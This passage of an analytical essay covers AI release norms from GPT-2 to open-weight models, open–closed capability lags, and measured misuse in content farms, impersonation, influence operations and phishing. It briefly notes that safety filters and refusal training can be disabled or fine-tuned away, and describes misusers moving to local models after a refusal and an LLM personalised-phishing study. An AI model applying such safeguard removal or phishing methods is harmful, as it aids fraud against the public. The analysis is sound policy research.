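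The delay for GPT-4 was about as long as the one for GPT-2, but most of it came before the announcement. Private testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company has access to the model. It also has two drawbacks. Testers find only what they think to look for, whereas OpenAI could watch what the public did with the smaller versions of GPT-2. Outsiders also cannot discuss a delay they do not know about. Zhang and Crootof could argue with OpenAI about GPT-2 while the company was still deciding, but GPT-4 was already on sale by the time the public learned what it could do. Developers later shortened such tests and sometimes published their system cards late.

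OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its design, the hardware and amount of computing used to train it, and how it had assembled the training data. It cited competition and safety. Safety is a plausible reason, since such details help others build a copy. Two students had rebuilt GPT-2 within six months partly because OpenAI had described its design and data. But a company with no concern for safety would also have kept these details from its rivals. Of the three kinds of material Solaiman distinguishes, OpenAI withheld the model, published more than before about its risks, and published much less about how to build it.

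OpenAI's leaders had also changed their minds about openness in general. When they founded the organisation in 2015, they said they would encourage researchers to publish their code. Björkegren quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, as expecting that in a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

### Copies and deliberate publication

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, formed in 2020 to build open alternatives to GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private the year before. In June 2021, EleutherAI published GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. It was far smaller than the full GPT-3 but close in size to a 6.7-billion-parameter version that OpenAI offered through its API. EleutherAI argued that researchers outside wealthy companies needed large models to study their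 safety.

Models of GPT-3's full size took longer to be released. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but Meta gave the largest only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. In July BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, published BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download it, under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.3 × 10²³ operations for OPT-175B and 3.7 × 10²³ for BLOOM, somewhat more than the 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

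OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private thus delayed a public equivalent by about two years. Newcomers with different policies published models, but Hugging Face and Leahy, who had both followed OpenAI's example in 2019, later helped publish models too. Hugging Face helped publish one that was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

The delay was much shorter for images. Stability AI made Stable Diffusion's weights public in August 2022, five months after the first outsiders had tried DALL-E 2. The software came with a filter for explicit images, which users could disable by editing a few lines of code. People whose requests OpenAI refused could now use Stable Diffusion instead. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list in September, crediting lessons from use and better safety systems. The timing suggests that competition may have played a part, but OpenAI had been widening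 access since April and might have opened DALL-E 2 that autumn anyway.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and invited researchers and officials to apply for the weights. It presented the application process and the non-commercial licence as ways to prevent misuse. By 3 March the weights were public. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down.

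The risk of such a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose 500 people receive the weights, each with an independent one per cent chance of passing them on. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than one per cent. Meta could have lowered the risk by approving fewer people, but that would have defeated much of the purpose of sharing the model with researchers. If a user of a hosted model leaks a password, the developer can cancel it.

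Programmers soon built many variants of LLaMA. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which was free to download and use for almost any purpose, including most commercial ones. Within five months, Meta had gone from vetting applicants for its weights to publishing them. This was a clearer example of a developer relaxing its own practice than any of the newcomers' releases.

The leak of the first LLaMA made further restrictions on that model nearly useless, but it did not oblige Meta to publish a better one. Meta argued that open models become safer because more people can test them, and it had red-teamed Llama 2 and trained its chat version to refuse harmful requests. Meta also had less revenue to lose than OpenAI by releasing its models openly, though that has no bearing on how dangerous the models were. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,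 wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", as TIME reported.

DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, in January 2025. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of a newsletter from that month describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version only that December. In August 2025, OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss, after testing a version it had trained for misuse.

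Licences also loosened. Epoch AI classifies OPT-175B as open for non-commercial use, BLOOM and Llama 2 as open with restrictions, and R1 and gpt-oss as unrestricted.

The table sets out both lines. Delay here means the time from the first announcement or limited access to general access.

| Date | Model | Form of release | Delay | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | API with a waiting list | 17 months | Revenue, the cost of running the model, easier response to misuse |
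| June 2021 | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Free download | None | Research outside large companies |
| March 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Hosted, for 200 people at first | About 6 months | Learning from use and improving safety systems |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B (Meta) | Weights for approved researchers | No general release | Reproducible research on large models |
| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | Free download, some uses prohibited | None | Research access to large models |
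| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Limited release to researchers, then free download | 12 days | Broad public access |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free website | None | Feedback on strengths and weaknesses |
| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Weights for approved researchers | 7 days, ended by a leak | Research access with less risk of misuse |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Paid website, API with a waiting list | None for subscribers, after more than 6 months of private safety work | Safety work first; technical details withheld for competition and safety |
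| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Free download, some limits | None | More people can test and improve an open model |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Free download, some limits | None | Wider access; Meta does not sell access to models |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Free download, no limits on use | None | Support for researchers |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Free download, no limits on use | Weeks, for extra safety tests | Access for people who cannot afford or use hosted models |

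### How far open models lagged behind

When a developer withholds a model, the public lacks its capabilities only until someone publishes a comparable one. Estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones vary widely. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind. In the same research, the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

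The two averages measure different things because the 2024 study compared models on separate tests, while the 2025 study combined many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each score a closed model reached, Epoch AI then looked for the first open model to match it, counting any difference that was not statistically significant as a match. This is sensible for noisy scores, but it shortens the measured lag because an open model can qualify while still slightly behind.

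The gap between open and closed models also swung widely around its average. Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in the summer of 2024. Then OpenAI's o1 moved ahead, beating Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on hard science questions and 29 on competition mathematics. Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on both tests. DeepSeek-R1 closed most of that gap within weeks. Using a composite of four tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

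The true lag is probably somewhat longer than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so their lead can be larger than public results show. Even so, the lag shortened over the period. A public equivalent appeared about two years after GPT-3, more than a year after GPT-4 and only months after o1.

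Epoch AI's researchers described the lag between closed and open models as a window in which policymakers and developers can assess a new capability before it becomes freely available. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that a widening gap would make open models less of a concern, because any danger would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, she said, governments would have to think much harder about open models, which no central body controls.

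### GPT-4 as a marker

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. It proposed that developers use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit. The Institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, and the total later reached 31,810.

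More than 30,000 people had wanted to stop training models more capable than GPT-4. The pause did not happen, and open models that anyone could download for free reached GPT-4's level in mid-2024. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the first to catch up, about 14 months after GPT-4, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. TIME used Llama 3.1 405B instead, which came out 16 months after GPT-4.

Open models then went well past GPT-4, the limit used in the letter. Less than two and a half years after the letter, OpenAI released the weights of the larger gpt-oss model, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's 2026 version of the index. The original GPT-4 scores 126. That 15-point difference is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

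This comparison shows how far the accepted level moved, but it does not refute the letter. The signatories were worried about training more powerful systems, and they did not predict that a freely available GPT-4 would cause a disaster. They proposed stopping at GPT-4 until developers could show that their safety measures worked. The release of an open model at that level is evidence about how dangerous such models are only if somebody also checks what people did with it.

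### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

The price of reproducing old work fell even faster than the lag. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost $43,000 to train, based on 32 Google processors running for 168 hours at a rental price of $8 per processor-hour. This is consistent with the roughly $50,000 of computing that Gokaslan and Cohen used for their copy in 2019. In late 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, a small program for training a language model from scratch. Willison reports in *nanochat* that it needed about 12 hours on a machine renting for $24 an hour, or about $288, to slightly outperform GPT-2. By January 2026 Karpathy had cut this to three hours and $73. He calculates in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that the price fell 600-fold in seven years, to about 40% of the previous year's price each year.

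The latest record run is even shorter. Apidog, a software company, reports that it took 1.65 hours and also beat GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests. Apidog puts the cost at $48, but it would be about $40 at Karpathy's rental price. Either figure is roughly a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

Better hardware accounts for part of the decline, but much of it comes from better methods. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a fixed set of eight processors. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI published first. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes on the same type of machine. At $24 an hour, the winning run costs less than 60 cents.

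These prices cover one successful run and leave out wages and failed attempts. They are also lower because of seven years of published research and better training data. The cheap runs are therefore weak evidence about whether nine months of delay was worthwhile in 2019, when a copy cost as much as a good car and few people knew how to make one.

The best new models, by contrast, took more computing to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. That requirement kept almost everyone from copying GPT-4 at first. Meta reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3.1 405B by using nearly twice as much computing as OpenAI had, but DeepSeek-V3, published five months later, scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of GPT-4's computing. The need for so much computing can therefore protect a frontier developer's lead for a while, but not for long after others learn to train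 more efficiently.

### Where norms tightened and where they loosened

Several norms became stricter at the companies with the strongest closed models. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 and GPT-2 but kept the weights of its main language models private from GPT-3 onwards, and much of the industry did the same. In 2023 the Biden administration asked AI companies to secure their model weights. Testing before release also became more thorough. In February 2019 OpenAI had supported its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model with selected samples and a list of possible misuses. By 2023 it was having dozens of outside specialists test its models and publishing what they found. The Decoder lists red-teaming, safety evaluations, system cards and rewards for finding flaws among the practices that became standard.

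Public access also loosened over the same years. Waiting lists shrank and then mostly disappeared, and developers stopped asking ordinary users how they planned to use the models. Published models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 405 billion in 2024, and more organisations published them. Björkegren cites research showing that since 2023 open-weight models and their developers have grown in number faster than closed models and their developers. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, most of them probably variants of a few originals.

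Safety documents improved at some companies and hardly appeared at others. Özcan and colleagues found that the French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without tests of dangerous capabilities. Testing became the norm for OpenAI's releases but was much more uneven among the most downloaded models.

### How far safeguards explain the change

For closed models, the claim that safeguards replaced withholding is partly right. OpenAI built controls it had lacked in 2019, described them publicly and widened access as it added more. Those controls also addressed its original objection to publishing GPT-2, which was that it could do nothing about misuse afterwards. If an API had been ready in February 2019, OpenAI could have let people use the full GPT-2 under supervision instead of withholding it.

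OpenAI never stopped withholding the weights of its leading models. The release of GPT-2 had let people both use the model and possess a copy of it. OpenAI later separated the two, making its models more widely available to use while becoming stricter about releasing their weights. Complete withholding was thus replaced by partial withholding, backed by safeguards.

The explanation also omits commercial incentives. Each step towards wider access brought in more customers as well as more information about misuse, so a company that cared only about revenue might have followed a similar timetable. A case in which OpenAI held back a profitable model because its safeguards were not ready would be evidence that safeguards determined the timing. The best candidate is GPT-4, which OpenAI spent months working on despite a strong commercial reason to launch sooner. Those months are evidence that safety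 work delayed the release, but not that the resulting safeguards were adequate.

Safeguards explain much less about the release of open models. GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM were not trained to refuse requests, so refusals cannot explain why their developers released them. Llama 2's chat model was trained to refuse, but users could remove that behaviour with further training. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests often don't detect the change. Licences have proved weak as well. Meta prohibited military use of Llama, but in 2024 Reuters reported that research institutions linked to China's army had used an old version to develop a tool for military use.

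Other motives explain the open releases better. EleutherAI and BigScience wanted to make research possible outside large companies. Meta did not depend on selling access, and after March 2023 it knew that its application process had failed. Each new release was also easier to defend because earlier models already existed.

Two kinds of safeguard work to some extent for open weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some of the data for gpt-oss, so that a downloader has to teach the model the missing material. It can also test the model before release on the assumption that somebody will remove the refusals. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss for further safety tests, noting that nobody could recall the weights once they were released. This was much closer to OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 than about ChatGPT.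 Other developers did not have to do the same, and that month Özcan and colleagues found that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish a model's weights.

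## Whether the harms feared in 2019 came about

By 2026 people had used AI for all four of the malicious purposes that OpenAI imagined in February 2019: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. Most of them used much better models than GPT-2. Companies and researchers have counted the AI-made material in circulation fairly well, but they have mostly had to guess at the damage it did, whether in lost money, reduced safety or false beliefs. More material doesn't necessarily mean more damage. For example, AI could write half of all spam without spammers earning any more than before.

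### Misleading news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026 (NewsGuard, 2026). An early count found 49 (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*). NewsGuard includes a site if AI produces a substantial portion of its content without significant human oversight, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an ordinary reader could take its articles for the work of journalists (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis et al., *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*).

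NewsGuard says that its total more than doubled in a year and that it now finds 300 to 500 new sites a month, but a doubling would average only about 125 a month (1,503 ÷ 12). Either the farms multiplied much faster in early 2026 or NewsGuard got better at finding them. NewsGuard had just built a new detection system with the software company Pangram Labs, and its published criteria for that system omit the condition about human oversight. It also sells the resulting list to advertisers, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even so, the increase from 49 sites to 3,006 is too big for better detection to explain easily.

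Evidence of damage consists mostly of individual cases. In October 2025 a site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Another site invented a story that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media spread it. NewsGuard does not estimate how many people read or believed these stories. The most visible losers are advertisers, whose automated systems place ads on such sites without checking their content. NewsGuard found 141 major brands advertising on them in one two-month period.

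NewsGuard links 358 of the sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Many of the others exist to earn advertising money, whereas people in 2019 tended to worry about political deception.

GPT-2 would have been a poor tool for running a content farm. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. Publishing 50 usable articles a day would have meant reading about 100 drafts, and content farms make money by not paying people to read drafts. Some early farms published articles that contained text identifying the author as an AI. This suggests that they used chatbots, probably hosted ones, although a downloaded chat model can produce the same kind of text.

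### Impersonation

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. These figures include scams that did and did not use AI, and the comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the AI-related losses with IC3's totals for the same types of fraud. One of these types, business email compromise, involves posing as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money.

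| Type of fraud | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| All types, including others | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

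The share could be too high or too low. IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise that scammers used it. But a victim can also suspect AI wrongly. Even when the victim is right, the fraud might have succeeded without AI, so the damage that AI caused could be more or less than $893 million.

Much of this money was lost to scams that have little to do with language models, so withholding a text generator in 2019 could not have prevented them. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and the FBI describes fraudsters promoting fake investment clubs with generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives. In "distress scams", which cost victims more than $5 million, fraudsters use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

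People also use models to impersonate others in writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to pose as at least six invented law firms, as real lawyers and as IC3. The group offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, then charged them fees in advance. ChatGPT helped it forge a New York bar membership card, but its most common request was to translate messages to and from victims. The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The scheme depended on a hosted product. GPT-2 could translate a little, but OpenAI found in 2019 that it did so less well than specialised systems. It produced only text, so it could not have forged the card.

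### Abusive and faked posts

OpenAI's evidence about social media comes from accounts it has banned. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of various kinds, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI learned of the largest operation it has described since then because a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. From these reports, OpenAI inferred that the operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. Its methods included mass posting, forging documents, filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts and impersonating American officials to frighten critics.

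Most campaigns that OpenAI has measured reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for high electricity prices and one attacking American tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed both campaigns in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by how far they spread, because they stayed on one platform and did not reach a wider public. A Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) did somewhat better. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though its typical social media posts got few views.

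These results probably understate the problem. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and it may catch careless operators more often than skilled ones. Views and followers are also a poor measure of abuse. A forged document or a hundred insults can frighten a dissident even if nobody else sees them, and a false complaint can get the dissident's account closed without reaching any audience.

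The Chinese user asked ChatGPT, a hosted model, to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later progress reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it. The reports also described running AI models on the operators' own computers, especially Chinese ones, which OpenAI identifies as open-weight. The refusal therefore kept OpenAI's product out of the campaign but did not prevent the campaign. This evidence comes from one user's paperwork, and OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, but outsiders can rarely see what happens after a hosted model refuses a request.

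### Spam and phishing

AI wrote 51% of the spam and about 14% of the business email compromise messages in a large sample of malicious emails from April 2025. Columbia Engineering reports that these figures come from a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks.

The researchers could not directly tell who wrote an email, so they assumed that people had written practically all emails sent before ChatGPT's launch. They ran detection software on those emails to estimate how often it mistook human writing for a machine's, then ran it on later emails. This is a sensible way to calibrate a detector, but the researchers would have counted any spam that GPT-2 might have written between 2019 and 2022 as a false alarm. The study therefore shows a rise since ChatGPT's launch, but not whether GPT-2 had contributed anything earlier.

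The study also measures how much spam AI writes. Wei Hao, the lead author, said that attackers mainly used AI to remove typing and grammar errors and had not changed their strategies. His adviser, Asaf Cidon, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that nobody should yet be concerned about AI-generated spam as long as it is only text. However, the sample included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it left out any that were good enough to get past its filters.

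A field experiment gives better evidence about what AI adds to an attack. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Given only a person's email address, their program searched the web for information about that person, then used language models to summarise it and write a tailored email. They recorded how many recipients clicked on the link.

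| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| The same email for everyone | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

When everyone got the same email, it made no real difference whether a person or a model had written it, so fluent text alone gave the attacker no advantage. Personalising the emails did, but people were still much better at it than the models. The models were far cheaper, at about $0.03 per email. Suppose a criminal pays someone $4 an hour and each personalised email takes 15 minutes, or $1. A thousand emails would cost $1,000 and bring 242 clicks, at about $4 each. A thousand AI-personalised emails would cost $30 and bring 100 clicks, at $0.30 each, so the criminal would choose the AI emails and send more of them, even though each is less likely to get a click.

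The experiment bears directly on release norms because Czybik and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Personalised phishing, unlike the law firm scam, does not require a hosted product, and they reasoned that an attacker would avoid hosted services to keep the operation secret. The experiment measured clicks rather than stolen passwords, and one university's staff and students may not be typical. However, the researchers did not try to optimise their attack, so a determined criminal could probably do better.

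### Jack Clark's second look

Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, reconsidered it five years later, after moving to Anthropic, a rival company. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He added that the misuses had mattered less than he expected and that the internet "still has integrity". The most disruptive use he saw, which OpenAI had not listed, was producing low-grade text to make money online.

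Clark blamed the error partly on imagining the wrong culprit. OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, although few organisations had comparable skill and money. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Clark is a little hard on OpenAI, which had predicted in its 2019 report on the staged release that easier tools would let unskilled people misuse such models.

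Clark also thought OpenAI had made strong claims on little evidence. It had tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible, which he considered useful, but it had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. This criticism has held up well. Judging by the later FBI figures, the costly forms of AI impersonation often rely on faces and voices, and a test might have shown how poorly GPT-2 could imitate someone in writing.

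The claim that the slow release backfired is more doubtful. Clark suspects that some people copied GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have copied it if the company had simply published it. He names OpenGPT-2, GROVER and Salesforce's CTRL as models that this reaction encouraged. OpenGPT-2 fits his account, but GROVER and CTRL fit it badly, because their developers had adopted some of OpenAI's caution.

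Clark concluded from all this that AI policy should rest on a few measures that make sense in any future. He had become wary of proposals to license AI developers or make large open-source models harder to release, because governments seldom give up a power once they have it. He still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do. He also argued that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. That is a good argument against trying to keep GPT-2 secret permanently, but OpenAI had only tried to delay its release. Clark acknowledged that strong regulation might become necessary if capabilities kept growing as he expected.

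### If the fear was mistaken

In 2019 many academic researchers thought OpenAI's claims about the risk were "overblown or disingenuous", as Fortune (2025) puts it. If the fear was overblown, one explanation is that finding an audience for falsehoods was always harder than writing them. People could already invent or copy falsehoods cheaply, but audiences have limited attention and mostly choose what they want to believe. For example, if an influence operation spent $100,000, including $5,000 on writing, free text would cut its costs by only 5%.

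Two cases support this. Operators connected with Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments and posted them from different accounts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, and others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI. This is close to a natural experiment, since one source supplied text of similar quality and the audience varied. The Russian campaign of August 2026 had built a fake research institute with a website full of articles. Although the operators had access to ChatGPT, OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from other people's work.

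The argument works less well for deception aimed at one person. A phisher can already reach the target by email, and personalised attacks were limited mainly by the time someone spent researching and writing them. AI removes most of that work. Romance scams are similar. One network that OpenAI banned used an automated chatbot to greet and flirt with targets, then passed them to human workers who relied on ChatGPT for translation and for emotionally manipulative messages. It appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Distribution mattered here too, because targeted advertisements brought the victims in, but the scam then needed a great deal of conversation.

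The argument does not apply to content farms, for another reason. They can earn money from automatically placed advertising, so they need some visits and very cheap articles, but not readers who want misinformation or believe it.

Persuasion research also complicates the sceptical view. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment by a large international team in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was better than people at leading others to an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. He considers this stronger evidence than the many studies that only test whether AI can write as well as a person. If models can change minds in conversation, a weak result for mass posting is little evidence of what they could do one to one. However, the participants had agreed to take part, so the experiment did not address the difficulty of getting anyone to listen, which is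 the sceptics' main point.

So the sceptics seem largely right about mass political persuasion through cheap posts, at least so far. They are on weaker ground with fraud.

### If it was right but early

OpenAI's list of harms describes the years after 2022 well. In November 2019 OpenAI added that misuse would become more likely once text generators were more reliable and coherent, which is roughly what happened. GPT-2 had been free to download for three years when ChatGPT appeared, and large-scale misuse became visible only afterwards. Between the two releases, models improved and became easier to use. On this view, GPT-2 was about two generations too early for large-scale misuse, coming before GPT-3 and the improved models behind ChatGPT.

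Checking only whether the predicted kinds of misuse occurred is a generous way to score OpenAI's 2019 forecast. OpenAI gave no date and no estimate of how common or harmful each misuse would be, so almost any later case of AI-written spam can count as a success. By a stricter standard, the record is mixed. OpenAI foresaw the kinds of misuse but overestimated how soon they would come and, in Clark's judgement, how severe they would be. It also largely missed advertising as a motive.

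Clark judged the harms "less significant than we thought" in June 2024, however. NewsGuard's count has more than doubled since then, and the spam study, the FBI's first AI figures and the phishing experiment all came later. None of these shows a catastrophe, but Clark was judging harms that were still developing.

If the danger depended on better models and products that were easier to use, GPT-2's harmless release is only weak evidence about the risks of its successors. People who call the 2019 warnings a false alarm and people who call them prescient can both be right, because the first group is judging GPT-2 and the second is judging later models.

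### If the harm came and people got used to it

Defences may have stopped most of the harm, or people may have stopped remarking on harm that continued. Either would make the alarm of 2019 look exaggerated in hindsight.

Society has clearly absorbed some of the harm. Barracuda caught every email in the spam study's sample, OpenAI closes accounts, and advertisers can pay to keep their ads off the content farms. PPC Land reports that when victims notified IC3 quickly enough for it to alert the banks in 2025, the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. No count of AI harm includes what companies pay for filters, the phishing training universities run, or the time people spend checking whether a message is genuine. Total losses reported to IC3 still rose by 26% in a year, so a great deal got through these defences, though nobody knows how much of the increase came from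 AI.

The evidence that people stopped noticing is weaker. The national press in the United States covered the spam finding, though some experts, including Cidon, reacted mildly. He had some reason to, because his team found that attackers were polishing familiar tricks rather than inventing new ones. But the study did not measure losses, and the later phishing experiment found that personalised, text-only emails could more than double the click rate. Whether text-based attacks deserve concern depends on how many attackers move from polishing their emails to personalising them, which the 2025 spam figures do not show.

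Habituation would be easier to detect if someone had measured the same harm in the same way since 2019. The official American record of AI-enabled fraud begins in 2025, because IC3 had no separate category for AI before then. Without an earlier figure, it is impossible to tell whether $893 million is a surge, a plateau or a continuation of fraud that victims were already reporting under other names.

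## How much an uneventful release should reassure, and how much it does

In the seven years since OpenAI published the full GPT-2, nobody appears to have traced a serious harm to it. This is evidence that the model was not very dangerous, but its strength depends on how often a dangerous model would have caused serious harm and how likely anyone was to notice.

### What a quiet record is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified update. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25. The rule is:

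odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous ÷ probability of the evidence if it is harmless)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause an average of h serious events a year, at random times, and people would notice a share d of them and connect them to the model. They would then notice an average of hd events a year, and the chance of noticing none in t years would be e^(−hdt), where e is about 2.718. A harmless model causes no such events, so the chance of noticing none is 1.

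Suppose someone in 2019 thought GPT-2 was as likely to be dangerous as harmless. They also expected a dangerous model to cause one serious event a year (h = 1) and people to notice half of these events (d = 0.5). After nine months (the length of the staged release) with no noticed event, the odds that GPT-2 is dangerous fall from 1 to exp(−0.375), or 0.69, which is a probability of 0.69 ÷ 1.69, or about 41%. After seven years without one, the odds are exp(−3.5), or 0.03, and the probability is about 3%.

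Nine uneventful months should therefore have reassured this person only slightly, but seven uneventful years should leave them with almost no doubt. This result depends heavily on how many of the events people would notice.

| Share of events noticed (d) | Probability of danger after nine quiet months | After seven quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 3% |
| 5% | 49% | 41% |
| 1% | 50% | 48% |

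If people notice one event in twenty, seven quiet years provide about as much evidence of safety as nine quiet months under good monitoring. Rare disasters have the same effect as poor monitoring, because the result depends only on the product of h, the rate of serious events, and d, the chance that anyone notices one. A model that would cause one serious event every ten years, with a 50% chance that anyone notices it, also leaves the probability at 41% after seven quiet years.

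For GPT-2, d was fairly high for misuse by amateurs and much lower for misuse by state-backed groups, because OpenAI mainly watched public forums. Watching for the wrong kinds of misuse also lowers d. Two years after opening access to GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

The formula also assumes that harm is equally likely in every month after a release, which is doubtful. By November 2019 programmers had built tools that connected GPT-2 to the chat platforms Reddit and Discord, but Solaiman and colleagues expected that turning such tools into a working system for misuse would take time. If a spammer needs a year to build that system, the first nine months will be quiet whether or not the model is dangerous, so they are not evidence that it is safe.

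Seven years also overstates the length of the trial. EleutherAI published the larger GPT-J in June 2021, and after that anyone intending misuse had little reason to choose GPT-2. If we count only the 19 months between GPT-2's full release and GPT-J's, the probability of danger in the main example falls to about 31%, not 3%. Better, though indirect, evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless comes from far more capable models that have been free to download for years. The damage that anyone has measured from them is serious in some cases but not catastrophic, and a weaker model would probably have done less.

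If we count releases instead of years, we can estimate the limit on risk with statisticians' rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Thirty releases without a disaster are therefore compatible with a 10% chance of disaster at each release, and it would take 300 to lower the limit to 1%. The rule also assumes that the probability is the same in every trial, but successive AI models differ, since developers release new ones largely because they can do more.

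### Why the next model is a new question

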